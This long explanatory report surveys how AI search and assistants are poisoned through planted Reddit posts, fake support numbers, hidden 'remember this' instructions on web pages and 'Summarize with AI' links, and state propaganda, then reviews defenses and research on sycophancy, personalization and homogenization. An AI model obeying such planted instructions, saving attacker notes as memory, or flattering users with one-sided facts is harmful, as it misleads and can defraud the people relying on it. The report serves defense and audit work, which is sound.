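In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* applied the finding to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The researchers did not test the attack on those companies' products, because that would have meant posting false content online. They only counted how often the agents cited user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's agent. Gemini therefore looks more exposed, although an agent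 can also use pages that it doesn't cite.

Some subjects were much easier to poison than others. When the altered page came up in the search results, a fictional roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but a fictional cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The attack failed for weight-loss supplements because the altered page never came up. The researchers think health authorities' websites dominate the results for those questions.

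After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit group on medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks there. In response, the researchers ran another simulation with 460 questions about supplements, in which Co-STORM named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

### Fake support contacts

The planted airline number ending in 0142 had real counterparts in Dark Sourcery, a campaign that puts false support contacts into chatbot answers. NEWSru.co.il reported on the campaign, drawing on the trade publication Israel Defense and linking to the original research on Vigilance's website. The researchers found attacks aimed at 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo, though chatbots will not have given out a false contact for every one of them. People who call the numbers reach a fake call center, which asks for their card details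 or charges far more than the real company would.

Aurascape had reported a similar campaign against airline customers in December 2025, and believed it was the first of its kind. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI-generated search summary that gave Apple Pay users a false support number. The evidence therefore comes from more than one company, though all three sell security or investigation services.

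The Dark Sourcery researchers contacted Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misinformation of this kind falls outside its vulnerability reporting program. OpenAI closed the report because the results did not reproduce consistently, since a language model's answers vary. That is a poor reason to dismiss this sort of attack, because if a false number appears in one answer out of ten, about 100 of every 1,000 people who ask will get it. Anyone reporting such a case should ask the question many times and report how often the false answer appears.

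### False notes in memory

Press reports in August 2026 about "persistent memory poisoning" trace back to Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article from the security company Forcepoint. It describes an assistant that reads a travel page with hidden text, which lists "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider and includes an instruction to remember this for future travel tasks. The software that extracts the page's text does not separate hidden words from visible ones, so the assistant saves the claim. A month later the user's flight is canceled, and the assistant recommends the fake company. A hidden instruction usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a saved note can affect later conversations, including those about other tasks.

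TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that such attacks have already worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Faizan's article includes a short simulation, in which the vulnerable agent looks for the exact phrases that appear on the attacker's page, but no test of any commercial product. The simulation illustrates how the attack works but doesn't measure how often a real assistant would save the note.

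TechRadar cites success rates for MINJA, an attack that academic researchers presented in 2025. An attacker typing ordinary queries got false records into an agent's memory more than 95% of the time, and the full attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. According to a January 2026 paper, these rates came from idealized conditions. Attacks through queries are also mainly a danger when an agent pools memories from many users, since attackers could otherwise reach only their own stored memories.

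The best evidence of attempts outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft. Its researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used about 50 different prompts to try to plant promotional notes. The companies hid these prompts behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". A typical prompt was an instruction to summarize an article and also remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts worked, and the success rate varied between assistants and over time. Such a note can also narrow later answers, for example by making an assistant take all its news from one outlet.

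### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison AI systems to protest against them. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on r/poison, a Reddit group that gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Posts by such activists led the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. One post quoted by AdNews blames a bite from the vice president, who had supposedly just died aged 205. The summary included the death, the date and the cause, but left out everything that made the post an obvious joke.

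The false answer lasted "for some time", according to AdNews, and appears to have been corrected. Reddit has taken no action against the group, which a Reddit spokesperson calls r/poisonai, because the company considers the posts clearly satirical.

The protesters object to AI companies scraping people's writing without permission or payment. A single writer can do little about this, but thousands of people posting nonsense might make scraped text less valuable. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* explains that it might also make future models too frustrating to trust. A defender could add that the tactic pressures companies to pay for text from sources they can check.

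Many people who share the complaint still object to the method. In Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli supports journalists' demands for payment and credit but wants journalists to work with technology companies to keep information accurate.

The main objection to poisoning is that it hurts people who have not scraped anything, such as someone who asks a search engine whether the president is dead. A joke about the safe dose of a medicine could injure a reader who never sees the original post. Poisoned search results harm readers quickly, whereas a protest group is unlikely to plant enough text to lower a model's overall quality. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies will accept some poisoned text to get the rest of Reddit's human writing. If he is right, the rabies story that misled DuckDuckGo's users did almost no harm to the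 scrapers.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Governments also try to influence chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports in nine days, as part of an Israeli-funded effort to make chatbots argue for Israel. The effect of such a site on chatbots' answers is harder to establish than the number of reports it publishes, and researchers have disagreed about this effect most sharply in the case of Russia's Pravda network.

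Pravda is a Moscow-based operation with 150 web domains and about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. Many observers took this as evidence of "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with propaganda so that language models will repeat it.

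*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports little evidence of grooming. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, the researchers add that most of those references were there to debunk the claims, and that they appeared mainly in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. They therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a chatbot finds dubious sites because little else is available.

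A test published in 2026 by GDI, which deliberately chose such subjects, produced a far higher rate than either of the others.

| Test | Questions about | Chatbots | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims the Pravda network had spread | 10 | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Kremlin-linked stories (13 prompts) | 4 | 5% |
| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 | About 70%, including contested claims |

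The choice of questions could explain most of the difference. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of its answers on obscure subjects and never on well-covered ones. A test with one obscure prompt out of 13 would give a rate of about 5%, and one with just under half would give about 33%. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, also argues that the first two results are compatible, because propaganda is most effective on obscure topics until they attract attention.

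Rates also change as journalists check a story. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, one about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump and the other about Ukraine's president banning Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers. This was a quick, informal test, but it suggests that old prompts will make chatbots look safer than they are on newly invented stories.

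Both explanations can be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. In that case, the propaganda campaign would have put the page there, and the chatbot would have used it because it found little else on the subject. On present evidence, Alyukov and colleagues seem right that people asking about well-covered news will seldom meet these claims. NewsGuard's warning applies better to obscure and very recent stories. None of these tests can establish whether Pravda's articles have changed what any model learned in training.

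The energy advice service's assistant should therefore be most cautious when its search finds only a few unfamiliar pages. It can say that it found no reliable source instead of building an answer from those pages.

### Why five copied pages count as one

An assistant can look for independent corroboration before it repeats a claim, but counting pages is a bad way to find it. Suppose it finds five pages stating that a certain heat pump lasts 30 years. The first is the manufacturer's press release. Two news sites reprinted it, a blog cites one of them, and a forum comment links to the blog.

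Suppose also that the claim started with an even chance of being true, and that a page with its own evidence is four times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Five such pages would multiply the odds by 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, and raise the chance that the claim is true to 99.9%. But here only the press release could have had its own evidence. The other four pages repeat the release and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, so all five multiply the odds by only 4 and raise the chance to 80%. If the manufacturer would have advertised 30 years regardless of the facts, the odds don't change and the chance stays at 50%.

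Propagandists exploit this mistake. Lawfare describes how a false story spreads through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarize the web pick it up and reinforce it. A hundred reports from one fake think tank should also count as a single source.

Copied pages often share unusual wording or the same error, appear shortly after one another, or link back to the same place. Software can group nearly identical pages, but it may miss the many reworded copies a language model can produce, so somebody should trace important claims by hand. Pages are independent when their authors had separate ways of finding out. For the heat pump, independent sources might include a laboratory's endurance test and an insurer's repair records. For an airline's phone number, the airline's own website is better evidence than any number of other pages.

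### Ranking and filtering what the assistant reads

The service can rank sources by their authority on the specific question. For example, the official scheme page should outrank everything else on the amount of a grant. Ranking by a site's general reputation is less safe, because scammers have placed files on genuine university and government sites.

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested a blunter rule, which blocked eight sites with user-written content. This stops attacks through those sites, but not through other forums or hacked websites. With the rule in place, Co-STORM fetched an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may not reflect the loss of firsthand accounts. The service could safely block Reddit for questions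 about grants, but Reddit might be useful for a question about how noisy a heat pump is at night.

Attempts to detect the planted text did badly. One common filter removes text that a language model finds unpredictable, but the snippets with planted text were slightly more predictable than genuine ones, so the filter would tend to discard the genuine ones. Checking the finished report for oddities did not help either, because the planted recommendation changed only a small part of it. The researchers also considered having a language model screen each snippet. They calculated that this would add 7–11% to the number of model calls if it screened only user-written pages and 33–61% if it screened every page, but they did not measure how much planted text it would catch.

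Another defense is for the system to mark everything it fetches as material to report on and take commands only from the user. Microsoft lists this among Copilot's protections, along with filters for known types of malicious prompt. The model may still follow a planted command, so the system should also ask the user before letting a fetched page trigger an action or add a note to memory.

Marking text in this way does not protect against ordinary false statements. The sentence about Sol Azteca recommended a restaurant and contained no command to the assistant. To catch it, the system would have had to look for an independent source confirming that the restaurant existed.

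### Memory that people can inspect and erase

Faizan proposes that an assistant store each note with its source, its date, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. The note about ABC Travel Support would gain 30 points for wording meant to shape future behavior, 30 for naming an unfamiliar company, and 20 because emergency contacts are a sensitive subject. It would gain another 40 if it contradicted an existing note about the official travel provider. The assistant would hold a high-scoring note until the user confirmed it, and could check the note again before using it.

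The points are Faizan's own choices and have not been tested on real notes. The simulation uses simpler rules, under which any unconfirmed note containing the word "booking" scores high enough for the agent to reject it. Many honest notes about travel would fail that test, while an attacker could avoid the suspicious words. Recording the source and checking for contradictions are more promising because they depend less on the attacker's wording.

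Users can partly protect themselves. Microsoft advises them to check where a "Summarize with AI" button leads before clicking it, to read their saved memories from time to time, and to delete any they don't remember creating. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may expose a planted memory, but the assistant could just as easily defend the recommendation convincingly, so reading the saved memories directly is safer.

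Deleting the note may not be enough. If the assistant has already recommended ABC Travel Support in a saved travel plan, it may read the plan later and pick up the false claim again. The service should record the source of everything the assistant saves, including summaries and plans that draw on earlier notes, so that it can find and erase everything that came from the poisoned page.

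## How chatbots and AI search narrow what people see

A chatbot can leave a homeowner badly informed about heat pumps even if every sentence in its answer is true and nobody has planted misleading material. At least five mechanisms can cause this, often together. The evidence for them is uneven because some researchers studied people, while others studied only the text that chatbots produce.

| Mechanism | Example | What researchers have tested |
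|---|---|---|
| The user's own wording | A search for "heat pump problems" brings up problems | People's searches, beliefs and one real choice |
| The system's choice of sources | The answer cites an encyclopedia but no owners' forum | Answers only |
| Sycophancy | A homeowner who sounds keen gets mostly reasons to buy | People's attitudes, judgments and decisions |
| Memory and personalization | A note about carbon emissions tilts every later answer | Answers only |
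| Homogenization | Everyone who asks gets one of the same few suggestions | Almost entirely answers |

### The user's own wording

Search engines and chatbots are designed to match their answers to the question, so a one-sided question tends to get a one-sided answer. Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

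Researchers first asked 768 people what they believed about six subjects, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way. The terms tended to lean toward what people already believed, but only weakly, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among another 713 people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they wanted to confirm a belief, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

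The next six studies, with 1,658 people in total, tested whether a slanted search term affects what people believe. Leung and Urminsky told each participant what to type into Google, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and assigned the terms at random so that both groups would start with similar views. After the search, the groups' beliefs differed on all six subjects, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). To check whether the terms themselves had influenced people, the researchers also gave 251 people different terms about caffeine but showed them all the same balanced results, and the groups' beliefs did not differ.

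Chatbot answers had a similar effect. In one study, 774 people each read ChatGPT 3.5's reply to a slanted query. Those who read replies to opposite queries ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their views on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. Slanted searches can also affect what people do. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

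The effect is probably much smaller in everyday use, because most people's own search terms are not slanted. In one study, among participants who chose their own terms, a one-point difference in beliefs before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterward, but the slant of their terms accounted for only about 7% of that link. When the researchers made other participants use a balanced term, the figure was still 0.55, so people mostly kept their beliefs whichever term they used.

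Searching by conversation may encourage people to ask more slanted questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans looked up universal healthcare, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities, then wrote a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot running on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, which included views on each side.

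Sharma and colleagues counted the queries that fitted a person's existing opinion and subtracted those that went against it. The difference was 1.5% of all queries for the search engine and 15% to 16% for the chatbot. Since people made only three or four queries each, the chatbot figure amounts to about half a query per person. The researchers also noticed that people wrote more expressively to the chatbot. One participant began a question about student loans by complaining that American colleges were greedy and overpriced.

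Everyone then read two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing article, while the gap for search engine users was 0.8. But the chatbot did not change people's opinions on the subject, and their essays were no more one-sided. Adding links to sources made no difference to these results.

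### The system's choice of sources

A list of ten links lets people choose what to read, but people who get an AI summary usually stop there, so most see only what the system drew from the sources it selected. *Answer Bubbles* cites a 2025 Pew study in which people clicked a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. They also clicked ordinary results about half as often as when there was no summary.

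*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared these selections by putting 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google to five systems: GPT-4o-mini with web search, GPT-4o-mini without it, Perplexity's search running on a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews, and ordinary Google.

| | GPT-4o-mini with search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of sources | 3 | 7 | 9 to 10 |
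| Encyclopedias and reference works, as a share of citations | 27% | about 10% | about 10% |
| News, as a share of citations | 7% | about 2% | about 2% |
| Social media and forums, as a share of citations | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

The researchers also compared the 100 sites that each system cited most. GPT-4o-mini shared about 40 of its 100 with ordinary Google, and AI Overviews shared about 81. The figure of 40 comes from an overlap score of 25%, which is the number of shared sites divided by the number of distinct sites on the two lists combined (40/160).

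The best kind of source depends on the question, so these differences don't make one system better than another. But somebody who always uses the same assistant can't tell which kind of source is missing. Huang and colleagues call this an "answer bubble", meaning that the answer depends on which system a person uses.

A system also selects information when it summarizes its sources. Huang and colleagues split summaries into separate claims and had a language model estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22 percentage points below the average for the pages cited alongside them, and pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below. A link to Reddit under a summary may therefore suggest that owners' experiences shaped the answer even if they contributed very little.

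Some of this may be due to the method, which scored each page by its best-matching passage and so favored long pages. When the researchers instead averaged the scores of all its passages, the apparent bias against short pages almost disappeared. Many forum posts are short, so this could explain part of their low score.

Searching the web also changed the tone of the answers. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text in GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search, and 1.0% in AI Overviews. The paper's abstract describes confident language as preserved, but words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, falling from 1.0% without search to 0.7% with it and 0.5% in AI Overviews. The balance shifted only slightly toward certainty, and a system that has just looked something up may have good reason to hedge less. The study did not have people read the answers,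 so it cannot show whether the choice of sources or the tone affected anyone's beliefs.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot narrows its answers by favoring whatever supports the user's view. Sharma and colleagues tested an extreme version in a second experiment with 223 people, using some chatbots that agreed with the participant and others that disagreed. The slant in people's queries was 43% with an agreeing chatbot, 16% with a neutral one and 12% with an opposing one, so opposition made little difference to how people searched. People did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

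In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured political attitudes directly in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih's news report *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the groups in the first experiment. Some people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o instructed to validate their views, some with a version instructed to question them, and some with an unmodified version. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

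Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. In the third experiment, the researchers tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The one-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, and validation made the conversation more enjoyable. People also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so users are unlikely to correct for the slant on their own.

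However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the unmodified chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to agree, which is different from what people encounter in an ordinary one.

Evidence about personal quarrels is closer to everyday use. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the site's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

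Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, according to the team's 2025 preprint.

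The sycophantic chatbot in this experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the result is more relevant to ordinary chatbots than those of the political experiments. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference arose because the sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves and how much because the other made them less sure.

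### Why biased advice can bring people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who had no chatbot, and their results are the best evidence against the fear that sycophancy polarizes people. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or where the stock market was heading. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or did not, and then decided.

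The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the two sides to move further apart. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than people with no chatbot.

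Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people make allowances for flattery. Suppose a chatbot endorses 90% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, and a homeowner thinks there is an even chance that buying a heat pump is a good plan. If the homeowner knows these rates, an endorsement should raise that chance to 60%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. A criticism should lower it to 20%, since 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The advice is therefore informative despite its bias, but people who underestimate the bias will trust endorsements too much. A homeowner who believes that the chatbot endorses only 10% of bad plans would put the chance at 90% after the same endorsement.

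People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which fits this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the effect was larger when the chatbot raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. On decisions with a right answer, using the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate.

Repeated flattery might still lead users into false beliefs. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a 2026 mathematical model in which a user proposes an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In this model, even a perfectly rational person can spiral into a false belief. However, the model describes an imaginary reasoner and doesn't show how often this happens to real people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule. Conlon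 and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's habit of looking for confirmation.

The experiments also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery, possibly because they made different comparisons. In the studies by Rathje and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that disagreed or withheld approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, which participants found less useful and less enjoyable. People may like roughly the amount of agreement they now get.

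The experiments suggest that chatbots can harden political views by giving one-sided facts. They also suggest that a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel leaves the user less willing to make peace than one that doesn't. But there is little evidence that ordinary chatbots make people's decisions more extreme in general.

### Memory and personalization

Personalization is the mechanism closest to the one Pariser described. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT changes its answers to suit a user's politics when the user has never named a party.

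The researchers invented one user with views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programs, another with views typical of Democrats, and a neutral third who expressed no views. They gave ChatGPT the first two users' views either through its memory or through custom instructions, which are standing notes that the user writes. They then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

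The answers varied with the user's inferred politics. "Economy" and "local" appeared more often in answers to the Republican user, while "democracy" and "global" appeared more often in answers to the Democratic user. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The neutral user's answers were closest in wording to those for the Democratic user with custom instructions, which fits other research that finds a left-leaning tendency in ChatGPT.

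The test used only eight questions and three invented users, so it can illustrate differences in ChatGPT's answers but not measure them reliably. Some of the differences will be due to chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the user and the question stay the same. Political views were also surprisingly hard to get into ChatGPT's memory. Repeating the statements up to ten times had no effect, and ChatGPT saved a view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion.

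In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied memory on a much larger scale. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations between people and chatbots, then hid each conversation among unrelated ones to imitate a long history. For each preference, they wrote a question on the same subject but in a different situation, so the preference was relevant but did not determine the answer. For example, a user who likes reading detective novels on vacation might later ask for a book to give a colleague.

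Six models answered every question ten times, with no memory, with the whole history in the prompt, or with one of five memory systems. Another model grouped the answers that would be equally useful to the user, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but with logarithms to base 2. For example, the entropy is 1.49 bits if ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, and 38% lower, at 0.92 bits, if they fall into groups of eight, one and one.

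| | No memory | Whole history in the prompt | Memory systems (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in entropy | – | +2% | −34% |
| Change in the number of groups | – | +2% | −25% |
| Questions for which all ten answers were of one kind | about 6% | 9.5% | about 34% |

The middle column shows that giving a model everything the user had written barely changed the variety of its answers on average. Variety fell when a memory system stored the history in its own form and retrieved what seemed relevant, probably because this made an old preference prominent in the model's input. The size of the drop also depended on the system's design. Entropy fell by 47% with mem0 but by only 22% with MemoryOS.

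Tan and colleagues kept only questions that had many good answers and that the preference could affect, so these figures are not typical of all questions. A question about a grant's closing date, for example, has only one right answer, so memory cannot narrow it. Some users will also welcome suggestions that match their tastes. The test measured only the models' answers, so it is unknown whether people notice the lost variety or think differently because of it.

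### Homogenization

Switching off memory does not restore variety, because a chatbot that knows nothing about its users can give them all much the same answer. In *MemBubble*, ten answers from Gemini 3.7 Flash without memory fell into an average of only 2.3 groups, and ten from GPT-6 Sol fell into 3.7. Tan and colleagues chose their questions because they had produced varied answers in an earlier test, so other open-ended questions may well produce less variety. If a thousand homeowners asked a model without memory which home improvement to make first, most of them would probably get one of a handful of suggestions.

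Reducing homogenization can increase personal bubbles, and vice versa. Memory gives each user a narrower range of answers, but it might make answers more varied across the population if users have different tastes. *MemBubble* does not show whether this happens, because it measured variety separately for each history and did not compare one user's answers with another's.

Real users have also received identical answers. In the chat-chamber experiment, ChatGPT made the same false claim to 16 of 25 people in India about their state assemblies. Churilov found that five coding models all invented the same 104 package names, so switching to another company's model doesn't always help. More encouragingly, *Answer Bubbles* found differences in the sources that systems use, so a second system will often at least look in other places.

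An omission is harder to discover when it appears in everyone's answers than when it appears in only one person's. Two neighbors who get different advice about heat pumps may find out when they compare notes. But if both of their chatbots leave out the cost of larger radiators, the neighbors will agree and may take this as confirmation, even though the two answers are not independent.

There is hardly any evidence on how homogenization affects people. The closest is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people with opposite leanings moved closer together. This is reassuring about personal bubbles, but it is also what one would expect if everyone consulted the same adviser. Such convergence may be welcome where the advice makes people more accurate. But decisions about taste or values, such as how much to give to a stranger, have no right answer against which to check whether people's judgment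 has improved or they have just become more alike.

### Whether filter bubbles exist

Pariser warned about search engines and social media, but later research gave his warning little support. The Reuters Institute's review of that research concluded that algorithms generally lead people to slightly more varied news. It found echo chambers mainly among a small minority of strongly partisan people who choose them. Sharma and colleagues cite work suggesting that people avoid opposing views less than theorists had supposed, and that some seek them out.

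This history is a good reason to be skeptical of similar claims about chatbots, but it doesn't refute them. The older studies mostly examined feeds and lists of links rather than single written answers. Also, two of the mechanisms with the best evidence in people, slanted questions and sycophancy, require only the user's own words in a single conversation, not the hidden profile that Pariser worried about.

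Chatbots can also widen what people see. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%. It fell even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, who also became less inclined to believe unrelated conspiracy theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that the approach also works on one of the oldest kinds of conspiracy theory.

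In these studies, the researchers set up the conversations to challenge a false belief. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for evidence supporting the same belief might have a very different conversation. The results still fit those of Rathje and colleagues, whose disagreeable chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme. In both cases, the selection of facts the chatbot presented seems to have mattered most.

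Costello and colleagues also retested their participants two months later and found that the effect had lasted. None of the experiments that found narrowing reports a comparable follow-up. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' study, for instance, spent about 20 minutes on the whole task. A filter bubble is supposed to build up over months, as one narrowed answer shapes the next question. A small shift in one session could grow that way, or it could fade within a day. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, let them use it for months, and measure both what they read and what they came to believe.

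## Testing for narrowed answers and widening them

Nobody can tell from one answer what it leaves out, so the energy advice service has to compare many. In a paired-profile audit, invented customers who differ in a single detail ask an assistant the same questions. The service can then see whether the answers change with the wording of the question, the customer or the assistant's memory.

### A paired-profile audit

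The service first writes three questions that differ only in slant. The first is about the benefits of a heat pump in an old house, the second about the problems, and the third about both. The service then invents two customers with the same house, budget and location. One has told the assistant that cutting carbon emissions matters most, and the other that a low upfront cost matters most. Each customer asks all three questions with memory on and again with memory off. Running each of these 12 combinations ten times produces 120 answers about a single subject.

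Repeating the same test shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health information, asked each question five times, while *MemBubble*, by Tan and colleagues, used ten tries.

Every try needs a new chat. With memory on, the service should also restore the original notes each time, because the assistant may have saved something from the last try. It should shuffle the order of the tries so that a change in search results halfway through isn't mistaken for a difference between customers.

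The audit has to use the product that customers use. Developers can test many models more quickly through an API, a direct connection for software, but the same prompt can get a different reply there because consumer products personalize their answers, according to research cited in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Because providers also don't fully document how their search selects sources, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of product recommendations, tested ChatGPT and Gemini through both the API and the consumer product.

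The service then compares the answers' sources and claims. Finding the claims an answer leaves out is harder because it requires a list of what the answer could have included. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built such lists for 100 requests for advice. They had models answer each request for 50 user profiles and pooled the suggestions, about 20 per request. They marked which suggestions would be useful to each user and measured what share of these the answers included. A list made this way can't contain a point that every answer omits, so the service should ask its advisers to add points of their own, such as the possible need for larger radiators.

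Suppose the answers mention radiators in 9 of 10 tries with memory off, but in only 2 of 10 when the assistant has the note about carbon emissions. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 180 comparisons, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. A gap between 9 and 7 would be no evidence of narrowing, since chance would produce one at least that large more than half the time. If the service checks dozens of claims, it may find a large gap by chance, so it should run a fresh set of tries for any claim that stands out.

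| What the service finds | Likely cause | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change with the wording, even with memory off | The user's own wording | Broaden the search or reword the question |
| Answers differ between customers only with memory on | Memory | Limit what the assistant stores and when it uses it |
| Answers differ between customers with memory off | Other account data, or a switch that doesn't fully work | Repeat the test with new accounts |
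| Every answer leaves out the same point | The choice of sources, or homogenization | Add sources, or try another company's system |

Another check on memory is to reverse the customer's note and see whether the advice reverses too. When Wang and colleagues did this in a test of whether models take the user's side, 94.8% of the responses switched sides.

### The effective number of sources

Counting the different sources in an answer overstates their variety when most of the citations go to one of them. The effective number of sources, exp(H), allows for this. H is the same entropy that semantic entropy uses, calculated here from each source's share of the citations. The effective number is how many equally cited sources would be just as varied. If ten citations split 4, 3, 2 and 1 between four sources, H is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.28, and the effective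 number is about 3.6. If they split 7, 1, 1 and 1, H is 0.94 and the effective number is about 2.6.

With base-2 logarithms, as in *MemBubble*, the effective number is 2<sup>H</sup>. GPT-6 Sol's answers there averaged 1.46 bits of entropy without memory and 0.67 bits with the mem0 memory system, equivalent to about 2.8 and 1.6 equally common kinds of answer.

An answer with three citations can't score above 3, so the service should pool the citations from all ten tries before calculating the score. It should also be wary of comparing systems that cite very different numbers of pages.

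The effective number doesn't measure viewpoints. Four newspapers with equal shares score 4 even if they all printed the same news agency story, though the score falls to 1 if the service counts copies of a story as one source. A single official review scores 1 even if it sets out several positions fairly. To check whether an answer covers the main arguments, the service has to use its list of claims.

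### Returning more than the user asked for

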